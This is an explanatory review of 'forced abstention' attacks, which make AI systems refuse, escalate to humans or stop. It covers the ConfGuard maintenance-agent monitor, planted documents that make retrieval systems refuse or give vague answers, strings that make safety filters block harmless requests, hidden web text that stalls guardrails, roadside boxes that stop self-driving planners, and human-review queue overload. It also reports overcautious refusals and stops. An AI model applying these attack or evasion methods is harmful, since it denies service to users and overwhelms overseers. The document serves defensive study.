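In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) measured both kinds of attack on an AI agent that schedules maintenance for simulated jet engines. A neural network reads the last 30 cycles of an engine's sensor data and predicts how many cycles the engine has left. A language model then looks up the relevant procedure and issues a work order. An attacker can alter each sensor reading slightly or plant text in the manuals that the language model consults. ConfGuard is a monitor that adds one check before the language model and one after it.

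The first check uses the fact that an engine's remaining life never rises, and that it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. ConfGuard takes the last 30 predictions it accepted for the engine, adjusts them for the cycles that have passed since, and finds their median. If the new prediction is too far from that median, ConfGuard abstains and hands the decision to a human, which Arunkumar and colleagues call escalation. For example, if the median is 80 cycles and the tolerance is 20, a prediction of 70 passes but a prediction of 15 goes to a human. ConfGuard also escalates if the prediction's margin of error extends too far below zero. Because the median includes only accepted predictions, an attack that ConfGuard catches cannot distort later checks.

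The second check compares the work order's urgency with a fixed rule. The rule requires immediate maintenance if even the optimistic end of the predicted range is dangerously low, no action if even the pessimistic end is safe, and an inspection otherwise. In one example, the range is 42 to 98 cycles, which requires an inspection, but a planted bulletin causes the language model to order immediate maintenance. ConfGuard rejects the order because it doesn't match the rule. The language model gets one more try, and after that a human decides.

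### How the clean escalation rate is set

A tighter tolerance catches more attacks but also escalates more clean cases. ConfGuard lets the operator set a target for the share of clean windows it escalates, and Arunkumar and colleagues chose 5%.

Scoring many clean windows and setting the threshold at the level that 5% of them exceed does not keep the escalation rate for clean windows at 5%, because the windows are not independent. Consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, and one rejection leaves the history out of date, which can cause further rejections. In a version of ConfGuard that looked back at only five predictions, a threshold set this way escalated 14% of clean windows.

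Arunkumar and colleagues instead run the monitor over the complete records of m clean engines and note the share of windows it escalates for each. They widen the thresholds until

(sum of the m escalation rates + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ 5%.

The extra 1 allows for the worst case on the next engine, in which the monitor escalates every window. With 50 engines, the rates can add up to at most 1.55, an average of 3.1%. The expected rate on a new engine is then at most 5%, if it resembles the engines used for calibration. The method needs at least 19 engines, since with fewer the extra 1 alone would exceed the target. Because widening a threshold occasionally causes more escalations, the method uses each engine's highest rate at a given threshold or any wider one.

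ConfGuard escalated 2.7% of 10,196 clean windows from 100 test engines. It escalated 8% of clean cases in the tests that included the language model, because those tests used only engines that had begun to wear out, and predictions for such engines are noisier. The 5% target applies to the average over engines like those used in calibration and does not limit escalations during an attack.

### What forced abstention did to ConfGuard

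Arunkumar and colleagues then looked for small changes to the sensor readings that would most raise the first check's score. With these changes, ConfGuard escalated 96.1% of queries. An attacker trying to get a false alarm past the first check in a single step succeeded on only 4.6% of healthy windows, and could not hide a failing engine at all. The percentages have different denominators, but that cannot explain so large a gap. Tampering could typically lower a prediction by 67 cycles, but the first check tolerates a sudden drop of only about 20, so an attacker must give up most of that effect to stay hidden but can use all of it to force an abstention.

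An attack meant to cause errors can cause abstentions instead. In another test, a fixed pattern of tampering designed to corrupt the predictions caused false alarms on 70.2% of healthy windows without a monitor. With the first check in place, false alarms fell to 0.6%, but ConfGuard escalated 94.3% of the windows.

A patient attacker can cause more undetected errors by lowering the predictions a little at a time, always within the tolerance, so that the median falls too. Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that an idealised attacker of this kind could cause false alarms on 63.8% of healthy windows. But this attacker has to know the thresholds and plan a new change for every window.

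The study also assigns a cost of $45 to an escalation, for half an hour of a human planner's time, $200 to unneeded maintenance, and $50,000 to a missed failure. In the combined attack, the attacker tampers with the sensors and plants text that attributes the odd readings to an instrument fault.

| Situation | Average cost per decision |
|---|---|
| No attack, with ConfGuard | $6.90 |
| Forced abstention, with ConfGuard | $43 |
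| Combined attack, with ConfGuard | $55 |
| Combined attack, with only defensive instructions to the language model | $587 |
| Combined attack, with no defence | $1,065 |

The $43 is 96.1% of $45. On these figures, forced abstention costs about six times as much as normal operation but far less than the combined attack on an undefended system, so ConfGuard looks well worth having.

However, the $43 is calculated as if a human were always free and always decided well. In a plant that makes 1,000 such decisions a day, escalations would rise from 80 to 961, and human work would rise from 40 hours a day to about 480. If the resulting delays caused one missed failure per 1,000 decisions, that would add $50 per decision and more than double the cost.

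### Making language models refuse

Language models abstain by refusing to answer, and an attacker can provoke refusals through the documents a model reads. A retrieval system searches a collection for documents related to a question and passes them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. If outsiders can add to the collection, as they can with customer reviews or a wiki, an attacker can plant a document that triggers a refusal. A business might do this to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries.

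In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) planted one document per question in the collection that a system searches for answers. Each document contained the question, so that the search would find it, and a passage refined by trial and error until the system stopped answering. Across six open models and two collections, the attack blocked answers to 28% to 73% of the questions the system had previously answered. Models that scored higher on a safety benchmark tended to be more vulnerable, perhaps because such benchmarks partly reward reluctance to answer. A document made for one model seldom worked on another.

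In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) planted text containing a plainly harmful request, which triggered the model's safety training. The attack blocked more than 60% of questions in many settings, and one planted text could block several questions.

Newer models resist both methods better. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried them on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The first blocked about 20% to 25% of questions and the second 2% to 6%, while their own method blocked 69% to 95%. Their method uses documents that make a harmless question look risky to answer, for example by inventing a legal order against disclosing the information. They refined each document on a stand-in system and never queried the target. They think the documents still work on the target because models from different companies refuse for similar reasons. Even when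 a filter screened new documents for hidden instructions, the method blocked an average of 62% of questions across nine models and three question sets, compared with 37% for the best older method in each case.

Many services also run a safety filter, a separate model that blocks requests it judges harmful. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, made filters block harmless requests by inserting a short string into the text that a user's software adds to every request. Strings of about 30 characters made the filter Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of harmless requests. That attack used the filter's internal parameters, but strings found from its outputs alone still blocked about 85% when placed at the start or end of the request. GPT-4o was much more resistant, refusing fewer than 16% of requests.

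This attack requires access to the user's software, through a security flaw or a template the attacker has persuaded the user to install. Someone with that much access could often shut the software down instead, but a user who sees refusals may not suspect an attack.

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training data can choose whom to deny service. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack meant to make a model refuse harmless questions on chosen topics, or from chosen groups such as lawyers, while answering all others normally.

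### Attacks on uncertainty estimates

A conformal predictor expresses uncertainty by returning a set of possible labels. It calibrates the size of the set so that the set contains the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 90%, on inputs like the calibration data. A set that contains nearly every label is no more useful than an abstention.

*The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tested three conformal methods on inputs with small adversarial changes. The prediction sets still contained the correct label at a good rate, but only because they had grown to include almost all the labels. An operator who checked only how often the sets contained the correct label would have missed the failure. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents an attack that searches for an imperceptible change to the input that makes the set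 as large as possible.

Training a classifier on attacked inputs does not reliably solve the problem. In the 2024 tests, two refined versions of this training improved accuracy under attack but often made the sets larger. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) describes a related problem in selective classifiers, where training can improve accuracy under attack but make the uncertainty scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The system then abstains on the wrong inputs. The paper proposes also training the classifier to keep its uncertainty estimate stable when an attacker alters the input.

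Some proofs put limits on forced abstention. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) considers an attacker who can corrupt only a limited number of training and calibration examples. It gives a test that can certify, for a particular input, that no such attack could add a label to the prediction set. This is consistent with the earlier argument against capping rejections, because the test assumes a restricted attacker and isn't guaranteed to certify every input.

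### Detecting an abnormal abstention rate

Arunkumar and colleagues have no defence against forced abstention, but they argue that the attack is conspicuous and that the calibrated abstention rate on clean inputs gives operators a baseline for detecting it. They also suggest limiting the number of escalations per engine. They tested none of these ideas.

Their own attack would be easy to notice because it causes a jump from 2.7% to 96.1%. Being noticed is a serious drawback for an attacker who wants to cause errors, but one who wants to stop work may not care. Even after an alarm, someone has to find the tampered sensors, and until then the operator has no predictions to trust.

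A smaller attack can go undetected because the number of escalations normally varies from day to day. Suppose each engine in a fleet of 100 needs ten decisions a day, for a total of 1,000. Without an attack, ConfGuard escalates 2.7% of them, or 27 on an average day. If escalations were independent, the daily count would rarely exceed 43, so an attacker could force about 16 extra escalations on an average day without triggering an alarm set at that level.

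But escalations come in runs, and they become more common as engines wear out. ConfGuard's 8% rate on worn engines would mean 80 escalations a day without an attack. An operator who wanted few false alarms might set the alarm at 100 a day, which would let an attacker force about 70 escalations on an ordinary day without triggering it. Blocking decisions about a single engine would take at most ten, which would raise the fleet's rate only from 2.7% to about 3.6%. A separate alarm for each engine could catch this, but 100 alarms would also produce many more false alarms.

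Planted documents can be even harder to detect from the overall refusal rate. Shafran and colleagues found that the search never returned their documents for questions they hadn't targeted, so blocking a few questions would barely change that rate. They also point out that language models often refuse for ordinary reasons, and that fact-checking cannot expose a refusal.

An attacker can also make a system give vague answers instead of refusing. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, planted documents that led to fluent responses that discussed the topic but gave no definite answer. On three older open models, they got such responses to about 80% or more of the questions, while outright refusals stayed below 15%. An alarm that counted refusals would miss most of these failures. An operator could have another model score how useful each response is, but that requires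 an extra model call each time, and vague responses also occur when the document collection lacks the information.

### Limits on each source

A per-source limit caps how many cases any one engine, user or account can send to human reviewers. If an attacker controls five of the 100 engines and the operator allows each engine two escalations a day, the attacker can force ten escalations a day instead of about 48, which leaves reviewers more time for the other 95 engines.

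This works only if the attacker cannot easily get more sources, for example by opening free accounts. The operator also has to identify the right source. When an attacker tampers with a user's software, the blocked requests come from the victim's account, so the limit would apply to the victim. Limits on uploads would do little against planted documents if one document is enough to block a question.

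Limits can also hurt the honest sources that most need help. In the ConfGuard tests, the monitor escalated an average of 2.3% of each engine's clean windows, but for one engine in ten it escalated about 7.6% or more. Worn engines have noisier predictions, so an engine that reaches its limit may be one that is about to fail.

### Why a hard cap brings errors back

A system that caps abstentions needs a rule for the cases beyond the cap. If it must answer them, errors rise, as the (q − β)/2 bound implies.

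ConfGuard's figures allow a rough estimate of the damage. Under the fixed pattern of sensor tampering, ConfGuard escalates 94.3% of healthy windows. If the operator capped escalations at 10%, chose at random which cases to escalate, and let the agent act on the rest, about 63% of healthy windows would lead to unneeded maintenance. At the study's prices, the average cost for a healthy window would rise from about $44 to about $130. The operator could avoid the unneeded maintenance by taking no action on cases beyond the cap, but then an engine near failure might get no maintenance, and a missed failure costs $50,000.

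ConfGuard's retry illustrates the same trade-off. Giving the language model a second try cut escalations on clean cases from 46% to 8%. But if an attacker makes a failing engine look healthier without triggering the first check, the language model often cautiously orders an inspection, which doesn't match the rule for the false prediction. That mismatch would send the case to a human without the retry, but with it the language model changes its order to no action, and the engine may fail. The retry raises the average cost under this attack from $205 to $840 per decision.

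Defences against forced abstention can have a similar drawback. Zhang, Xiong and Mao tried two existing defences on safety filters. Both reduced the attack's success, but the filters then caught less than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones even without an attack.

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a time limit on guardrails, which are language models that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. The researchers hid text on a web page that made the guardrail reason at great length, raising the average time per check on a test shopping site from 1.3 seconds to 35. They then limited each check to 30 seconds. When the system allowed actions that the guardrail had not judged in time, the agent entered payment details and placed an order without review. When the system blocked those actions instead, it stopped 34 of 55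 actions, and the agent completed three of its ten shopping tasks, compared with five when there was no attack.

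## When stopping is not safe: driving and real-time control

When a guardrail blocks an AI agent's purchase, the shopping basket stays unchanged until somebody looks at it. A car at motorway speed can't wait safely like this. Its controller sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor many times a second, and if the commands stop, the car keeps rolling. For a controller, abstaining therefore means switching to a backup action, such as braking or asking the driver to take over. The backup has its own risks, which depend heavily on when the switch happens.

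### Which states a backup can rescue

Engineers call a machine's state admissible if it breaks no safety limit at that moment. For a car approaching a stationary lorry, every state before a collision is admissible. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a smaller recoverable set, made up of the admissible states from which a backup controller can take over and keep the machine in the recoverable set from then on.

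Suppose the backup brakes at a steady 5 m/s². A car with speed v needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, so its state is recoverable if

gap to the lorry ≥ v²/10.

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the car needs 6 seconds and 90 metres to stop. If it is 60 metres from the lorry, its state is still admissible but no longer recoverable. If the controller abstains at that point, the backup brakes as designed, but the car still hits the lorry at about 17 m/s.

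For machines with more moving parts, the set can be harder to write down. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a common form, xᵀPx < 1, where x lists the quantities that make up the state, such as position and speed, and P is a matrix of fixed numbers that goes with the backup controller's settings. With two quantities, the set is the inside of an ellipse. A computer can check whether the machine is inside the set with a few multiplications. While the machine is inside, any other controller may run it, even a poorly understood one.

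The abstention rules in earlier sections do not account for this set. ConfGuard, for example, tests whether a prediction can be trusted, not whether a machine could still stop. In a car with a similar rule, the score might not cross the threshold until the lorry was 60 metres away.

### How the Simplex architecture switches in time

The Simplex architecture ties the switch to the recoverable set. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, with a simple backup that engineers have proved safe. A decision module chooses between them in a repeating cycle:

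1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module works out which states that action could lead to before the next check.
3. If all of those states are recoverable, the machine carries out the action.
4. If any of them is not, the backup takes over while the current state is still recoverable.

*Certified Control* (2021) explains why this design is attractive for self-driving cars. The safety argument rests on the backup and the switch, so the complex controller can include neural networks even though they are hard to verify.

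The decision module has to switch before the machine reaches the edge of the recoverable set, because the machine keeps moving between checks. Suppose the checks are 0.1 seconds apart and the complex controller can accelerate the car at up to 3 m/s². Between checks, a car at 30 m/s could travel 3 metres and reach 30.3 m/s, from which braking takes almost 92 metres. The module must therefore switch when the gap falls below about 95 metres, rather than the 90 metres needed to brake from 30 m/s.

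Safe switching depends on the braking figure being right. On a wet road where the car can manage only 2.5 m/s², stopping takes 180 metres. A decision module that still assumed 5 m/s² would switch at 95 metres, and the car would hit the lorry at more than 20 m/s. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) identifies the general constraint on safe switching as how well designers have described the recoverable region. Designers can assume a wet road all the time, but then the backup takes over far too early on dry ones. That assumption also shrinks the recoverable region, so an attacker needs a smaller disturbance to trigger the switch and force abstention.

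Other designs do more of the checking while the machine runs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to prove the backup safe in advance. A decision module checks proposed sequences of commands, and if it cannot approve a new one, the machine follows a stored sequence that the module has already approved. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks provably kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. An attacker who slowed the check down, as Zhou and colleagues did with guardrails, would only make the machine follow the approved sequence.

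An aircraft can't stop in flight, so it needs a different kind of backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

If the recoverable set is correct and the decision module reads the state correctly, an attacker who triggers the switch cannot make the machine break its safety limits, but they can still make a car brake whenever they like. The proof also covers only the limits the designer wrote down. If the only limit is that the car must not hit anything ahead of it, a car stopped in the fast lane meets that limit, even though another car could hit it from behind.

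### Ten seconds at motorway speed

Timing is a much worse problem when the fallback is a driver. At 30 m/s, a car travels 300 metres during a ten-second handover, more than three times the distance it needs to brake. If the car gave up control as soon as it signalled the driver to take over, nobody would be driving for those 300 metres.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) deals with this by keeping the system in charge during the handover. The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. In the version that took effect in January 2023, a handover works as follows:

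1. The system asks the driver to take over and continues to drive. It may slow down, but it may not normally stop the car. Any built-in screen that the driver was using for something else switches off.
2. Within 4 seconds, the warnings become more insistent.
3. If the driver has not taken over, the system begins to bring the car to a stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s².

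After a severe failure, the system may begin the stop at once.

If the driver never responds, a car at 30 m/s travels 300 metres during the request to take over and another 112 while braking, so it needs at least 17.5 seconds and 412 metres to stop. At 130 km/h, it needs about 525 metres.

Gentle braking protects the traffic behind. Suppose a second car follows 30 metres back at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the first car brakes at 4 m/s², the gap never falls below about 19 metres, but if it brakes at 8 m/s², the second car runs into it.

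If a handover is planned, for example at a motorway exit, the system must request it early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver does nothing. For an unexpected event such as roadworks, the system makes the request when it detects the event, which may leave the car much less than 412 metres. The system must then avoid a collision by itself, braking as hard as necessary. The regulation therefore treats the driver as a fallback but requires the car to cope if the driver does not respond.

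Measured takeover times support this caution. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a motorway simulator, with no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for drivers occupied with another task. Ten seconds would be enough for a typical driver, but at 30 m/s the slowest would travel about 770 metres before taking over. In another simulator experiment, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers who had resumed control needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

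An attacker could exploit these rules. The regulation lists roadworks and missing lane markings among the unexpected events that call for a handover, and someone could fake roadworks with some traffic cones. If the driver responds promptly, the attack achieves little. If not, the car stops, and the driver cannot use the system again until they restart the engine. One forced abstention can therefore disable the system for much longer than the disturbance lasts.

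### Air France 447

A handover can fail even when the people taking over are at the controls and respond at once. This happened on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. It crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, described the accident in its final report in 2012.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. This abstention was justified because the autopilot no longer had a reliable speed reading. The aircraft was flying level and fully controllable. The procedure for unreliable speed readings was to hold a set pitch angle and engine thrust until the fault cleared. The readings on the captain's side were correct again after 29 seconds.

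The pilot who took over pulled the nose up instead. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The loss of speed readings had disconnected the autopilot and removed the automatic protection that normally prevents a pilot from stalling an A330. The pilots therefore took over an aircraft that was easier to stall than the one they were used to, when they knew least about its speed. The BEA also found that the pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

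When the autopilot disconnected, a pilot following the procedure could still have kept the aircraft safe. If the backup had been a verified controller, that would have been enough. But whether a state is recoverable depends on what the backup will actually do, and nobody had established what a surprised crew would do. One accident can't show how often such handovers fail, and the BEA also studied earlier cases of the same fault in which the crews kept control.

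The UN rule for cars would not have covered this kind of failure either. Its automatic stop is for a driver who doesn't respond. Once the driver takes control, the handover is complete, even if they then steer the wrong way.

### What counts as a minimal risk condition

Under driving standards, an automated vehicle that cannot continue should reach a state called the minimal risk condition. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, defines it as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The vehicle has to stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road, and should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules but left the definition unchanged.

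Under both the EU and the UN rules, whether a stopping place is acceptable depends on the alternatives. The UN regulation accepts a stop in the car's own lane if the system cannot reach anywhere better, which is reasonable for a car whose steering has failed. But if the car cannot reach somewhere better, such as a hard shoulder, almost any position might qualify. An attacker can exploit this by choosing where to force the stop. In a single-lane tunnel, the lane itself may be the safest place within reach, so a car could comply fully while blocking everyone behind it.

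Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has worked on the industry's definitions, wrote *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* after a power cut in San Francisco left robotaxis standing in intersections and traffic lanes. He argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition also needs an absolute minimum, or "floor", based on what a human driver would do. By his test, a vehicle that pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help has not reached a minimal risk condition if a human driver would not have paused there.

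SAE, the engineering association whose levels of driving automation regulators widely use, requires a level 4 vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 vehicle can rely on a person to take over. Smith suggests that a robotaxi that waits in live traffic for instructions is arguably level 3, even with no one in the driver's seat, which would put it in a different legal and technical category from a level 4 vehicle.

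His test distinguishes stops that a human driver would also make, such as stopping in the lane with a dead engine, from stops that a human driver would not make, such as stopping for two cardboard boxes on the verge. The two kinds look identical from outside. A forced abstention is usually of the second kind, because the vehicle works and the road is clear. The test is harder to apply in cases such as thick smoke, where careful drivers might disagree about whether to stop.

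The length of the stop also matters. Under the EU rules, the vehicle may set off again only after its own checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. A remote operator is not allowed to drive the vehicle, but can ask the system to move it to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. Moving 100 metres at that speed takes a minute, plus any wait for an operator.

### Cardboard boxes beside the road

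The case of the two boxes comes from an experiment in *Too Afraid to Drive* by Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), who looked for ways to stop a self-driving car without touching it and without deceiving its sensors or blocking its path. They tested three versions of planning software, which decides whether a car should continue, change lanes or stop. Two came from Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and one from Autoware, another open-source system.

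The testing tool PlanFuzz began with rules about when a car ought to keep going. One was that stationary objects entirely off the road should not stop it. PlanFuzz placed simulated objects near the car, moved any that broke the rules, and searched for positions that brought the planner's code closer to a decision to stop. It found nine flaws: seven could stop the car permanently, one could prevent it from making a necessary lane change, and one caused an emergency stop. A standard software-testing tool found none of the nine in 24 hours.

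One of the flaws in Apollo came down to a subtraction. The planner kept 0.4 metres clear of every stationary object and treated a lane as blocked if the space left was narrower than the car, which it took to be 2.11 metres wide. With boxes just outside both edges of the lane,

usable width = lane width − 2 × 0.4 metres.

A 2.8-metre lane therefore had a usable width of 2.0 metres, and the planner treated it as blocked although it was empty. Wan and colleagues use a 2.7-metre lane, the minimum width for urban areas, which leaves 1.9 metres. The attack could work in any lane narrower than 2.91 metres. On a single-lane road, the car would wait as long as the boxes stayed.

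Autoware's planner was even more cautious. It kept 1.2 metres clear on each side, which made single-lane roads up to 4.35 metres wide vulnerable. On a 2.7-metre road, the attacker could place each box more than 80 centimetres outside the lane. In a simulation, the car stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. The researchers also drove a real car by hand past a cardboard box and a bin beside a marked lane. When they fed the sensor recordings to Autoware, it decided to stop in every frame.

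The other flaws had similar causes. At a junction with stop signs, Apollo waited for every vehicle and bicycle that had arrived earlier, and it counted anything within 5 metres of a lane. Two bicycles parked off the road could keep the car waiting at an empty junction forever. In another attack, a driver following closely behind could stop the car from changing lanes, because the planner treated the vehicle behind as if it were already in the next lane.

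PlanFuzz gave the planners the exact position of every object, so none of these stops came from uncertainty about what the sensors had detected. Better uncertainty estimates would not have prevented them, because the rules about safe distances were too strict.

The software is several years old, and the results don't show how today's robotaxis would react. Some commercial cars behaved similarly at the time, though. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo robotaxi that got stuck for more than ten minutes at traffic cones that were not blocking the road. It called for remote help twice, which made things worse, and a road crew eventually had to come. The car's display showed its surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspected that the planner was the cause, but they could not confirm it.

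Only one of the nine flaws was probably a programming error. The other eight came from cautious settings, which are harder to fix. A buffer of 0.29 metres would have let the car through the 2.7-metre lane, but it would also have let the car pass closer to real hazards everywhere else. Wan and colleagues suggest varying the buffer with speed, since a slow car needs less room. The car could then slow down and pass instead of stopping, so an attacker with two boxes could delay it only briefly. They left the design of this buffer to future work because it would also have to account for vehicle size and road conditions.

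### Rules for cars that stop and cars that don't

Regulators have begun to deal with vehicles that stop where they shouldn't. NBC Palm Springs' *Robotaxis Can’t Run from the Law* (2026) reports that California's new rules followed incidents in which robotaxis stalled in busy intersections and obstructed emergency vehicles. Companies must now answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local officials can electronically close an area to driverless cars during an emergency, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Inside Global Tech reports that companies must also tell first responders how to remove a vehicle from the road, and that since July 2026 police can issue companies notices for traffic violations. These measures shorten a bad stop or penalise it afterwards, but they do little to prevent an attacker from causing one.

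A United Nations forum took a broader approach on 24 June 2026, when it adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must make a documented case that their system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also keep monitoring and reporting its performance on the road (UN News, 2026). The drafting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) shows that the regulation relies more on this evidence than on fixed tests with a pass mark.

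Such evidence is useful only if it includes unsafe stops. In April 2026, SAE noted that the draft did not require manufacturers to report when a vehicle reached its "mitigated risk condition", the new name for the minimal risk condition, in an unsafe place. The draft also did not define an unsafe place, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Under such rules, a car that blocked a fire station could count as a success. The negotiators amended the fallback requirements again before the vote in June, so the adopted text may differ on this point.

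Regulators also have to guard against the opposite error, in which a car keeps driving when it should stop. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo robotaxis drove into a construction closure on a California freeway, and a day later another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the construction closure. It had suspended freeway rides in May after similar incidents and resumed them in late July. A fleet that stopped at every cone would have avoided these incursions, but an attacker could easily have brought it to a halt.

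Waymo responded to the ban by pausing freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The pause is a form of abstention, but the decision comes before the journey starts, when the car can take a different route and perhaps arrive later. A car that abstains at 30 m/s needs at least 90 metres of clear road and somewhere safe to stop.

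## When more cases are deferred than people can review

A robotaxi that stops because it is uncertain may refer the decision to a person. A filter or maintenance agent that defers also refers its decision to a person. How long each decision takes depends on how many other cases are waiting for the same people.

### Why waiting times rise so steeply

Utilisation, u, is the rate at which cases reach human reviewers divided by the rate at which they can clear them. For a selective classifier, *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) calculates it as

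u = (inputs per hour × abstention rate) / (number of reviewers × cases each clears per hour).

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs an hour and abstains on 1% of them, all honest. Reviewers then get 100 cases an hour. Five reviewers who each clear 30 an hour can handle 150, so u is 100/150, or about 0.67.

A queue still forms at times, because cases arrive unevenly and reviewers can't use a quiet spell to get ahead. The busier they are, the longer it takes them to catch up after a cluster of cases. In the standard model, cases arrive independently and review times vary at random. The average wait before a review starts is then

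C / (capacity × (1 − u)),

where capacity is the 150 cases an hour that the team can clear and C is the probability that a new case finds every reviewer busy. As u approaches 1, the wait grows without limit.

| Rejected inputs the attacker adds per hour | Utilisation | Average wait in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 24 seconds |
| 35 | 0.90 | 3 minutes |
| 45 | 0.97 | 11 minutes |
| 48 | 0.99 | 29 minutes |
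| 50 or more | 1 or more | Grows without limit |

An attacker can therefore fill the team's remaining capacity with 50 rejected inputs an hour, or 0.5% of traffic. If they add 100, the team receives 200 cases an hour and clears 150, so 400 are waiting after eight hours. If the reviewers take cases in order, any case that arrives at that point, honest or injected, waits about 2.7 hours. If the attacker stops, the backlog shrinks by only 50 cases an hour and takes another eight hours to clear.

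Hiring more reviewers is of limited help, because each one costs the operator a salary, and an attacker can cancel out the added capacity by submitting 30 more inputs an hour.

The PQ guarantee permits all of this. Even without an attack, the 5.9% bound from the earlier example would allow about 590 false rejections an hour, far more than the 150 cases this team can clear.

The waits in the table also depend on cases arriving independently. If each hour's 100 honest cases all arrived at the start of the hour, u would still be 0.67, but the average wait would be about 20 minutes instead of 24 seconds. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, 2019) studies this problem for centres that give remote help to driverless cars. It calculates how likely large batches of requests are to exceed a centre's capacity, and how many agents the centre needs as a result.

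### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But sometimes a car asked a remote agent to confirm that it could go, and waited for an answer. Waymo had set up these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

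Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first signals went dark at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and the agents fell behind. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a response, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to depots.

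Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to collect it. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The 1,593 figure counts stops, and one car can stop several times, but the county transportation authority (SFCTA) and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

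The city's own count, in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), was 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. An ambulance sent at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building.

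Waymo later told a city hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the telephone line it runs for emergency services, SFCTA reported. City dispatchers called the line 31 times, including one call that lasted 53 minutes, and spent more than two and a half hours on it in total, mostly on hold.

The city warns that its records probably miss many incidents, and that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and most were unrelated to robotaxis.

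No attacker was involved, but the case shows how one event can make many systems abstain at almost the same time when they run the same software and face the same unfamiliar conditions. A company that plans its staffing as if each car's requests were independent will badly underestimate such a surge.

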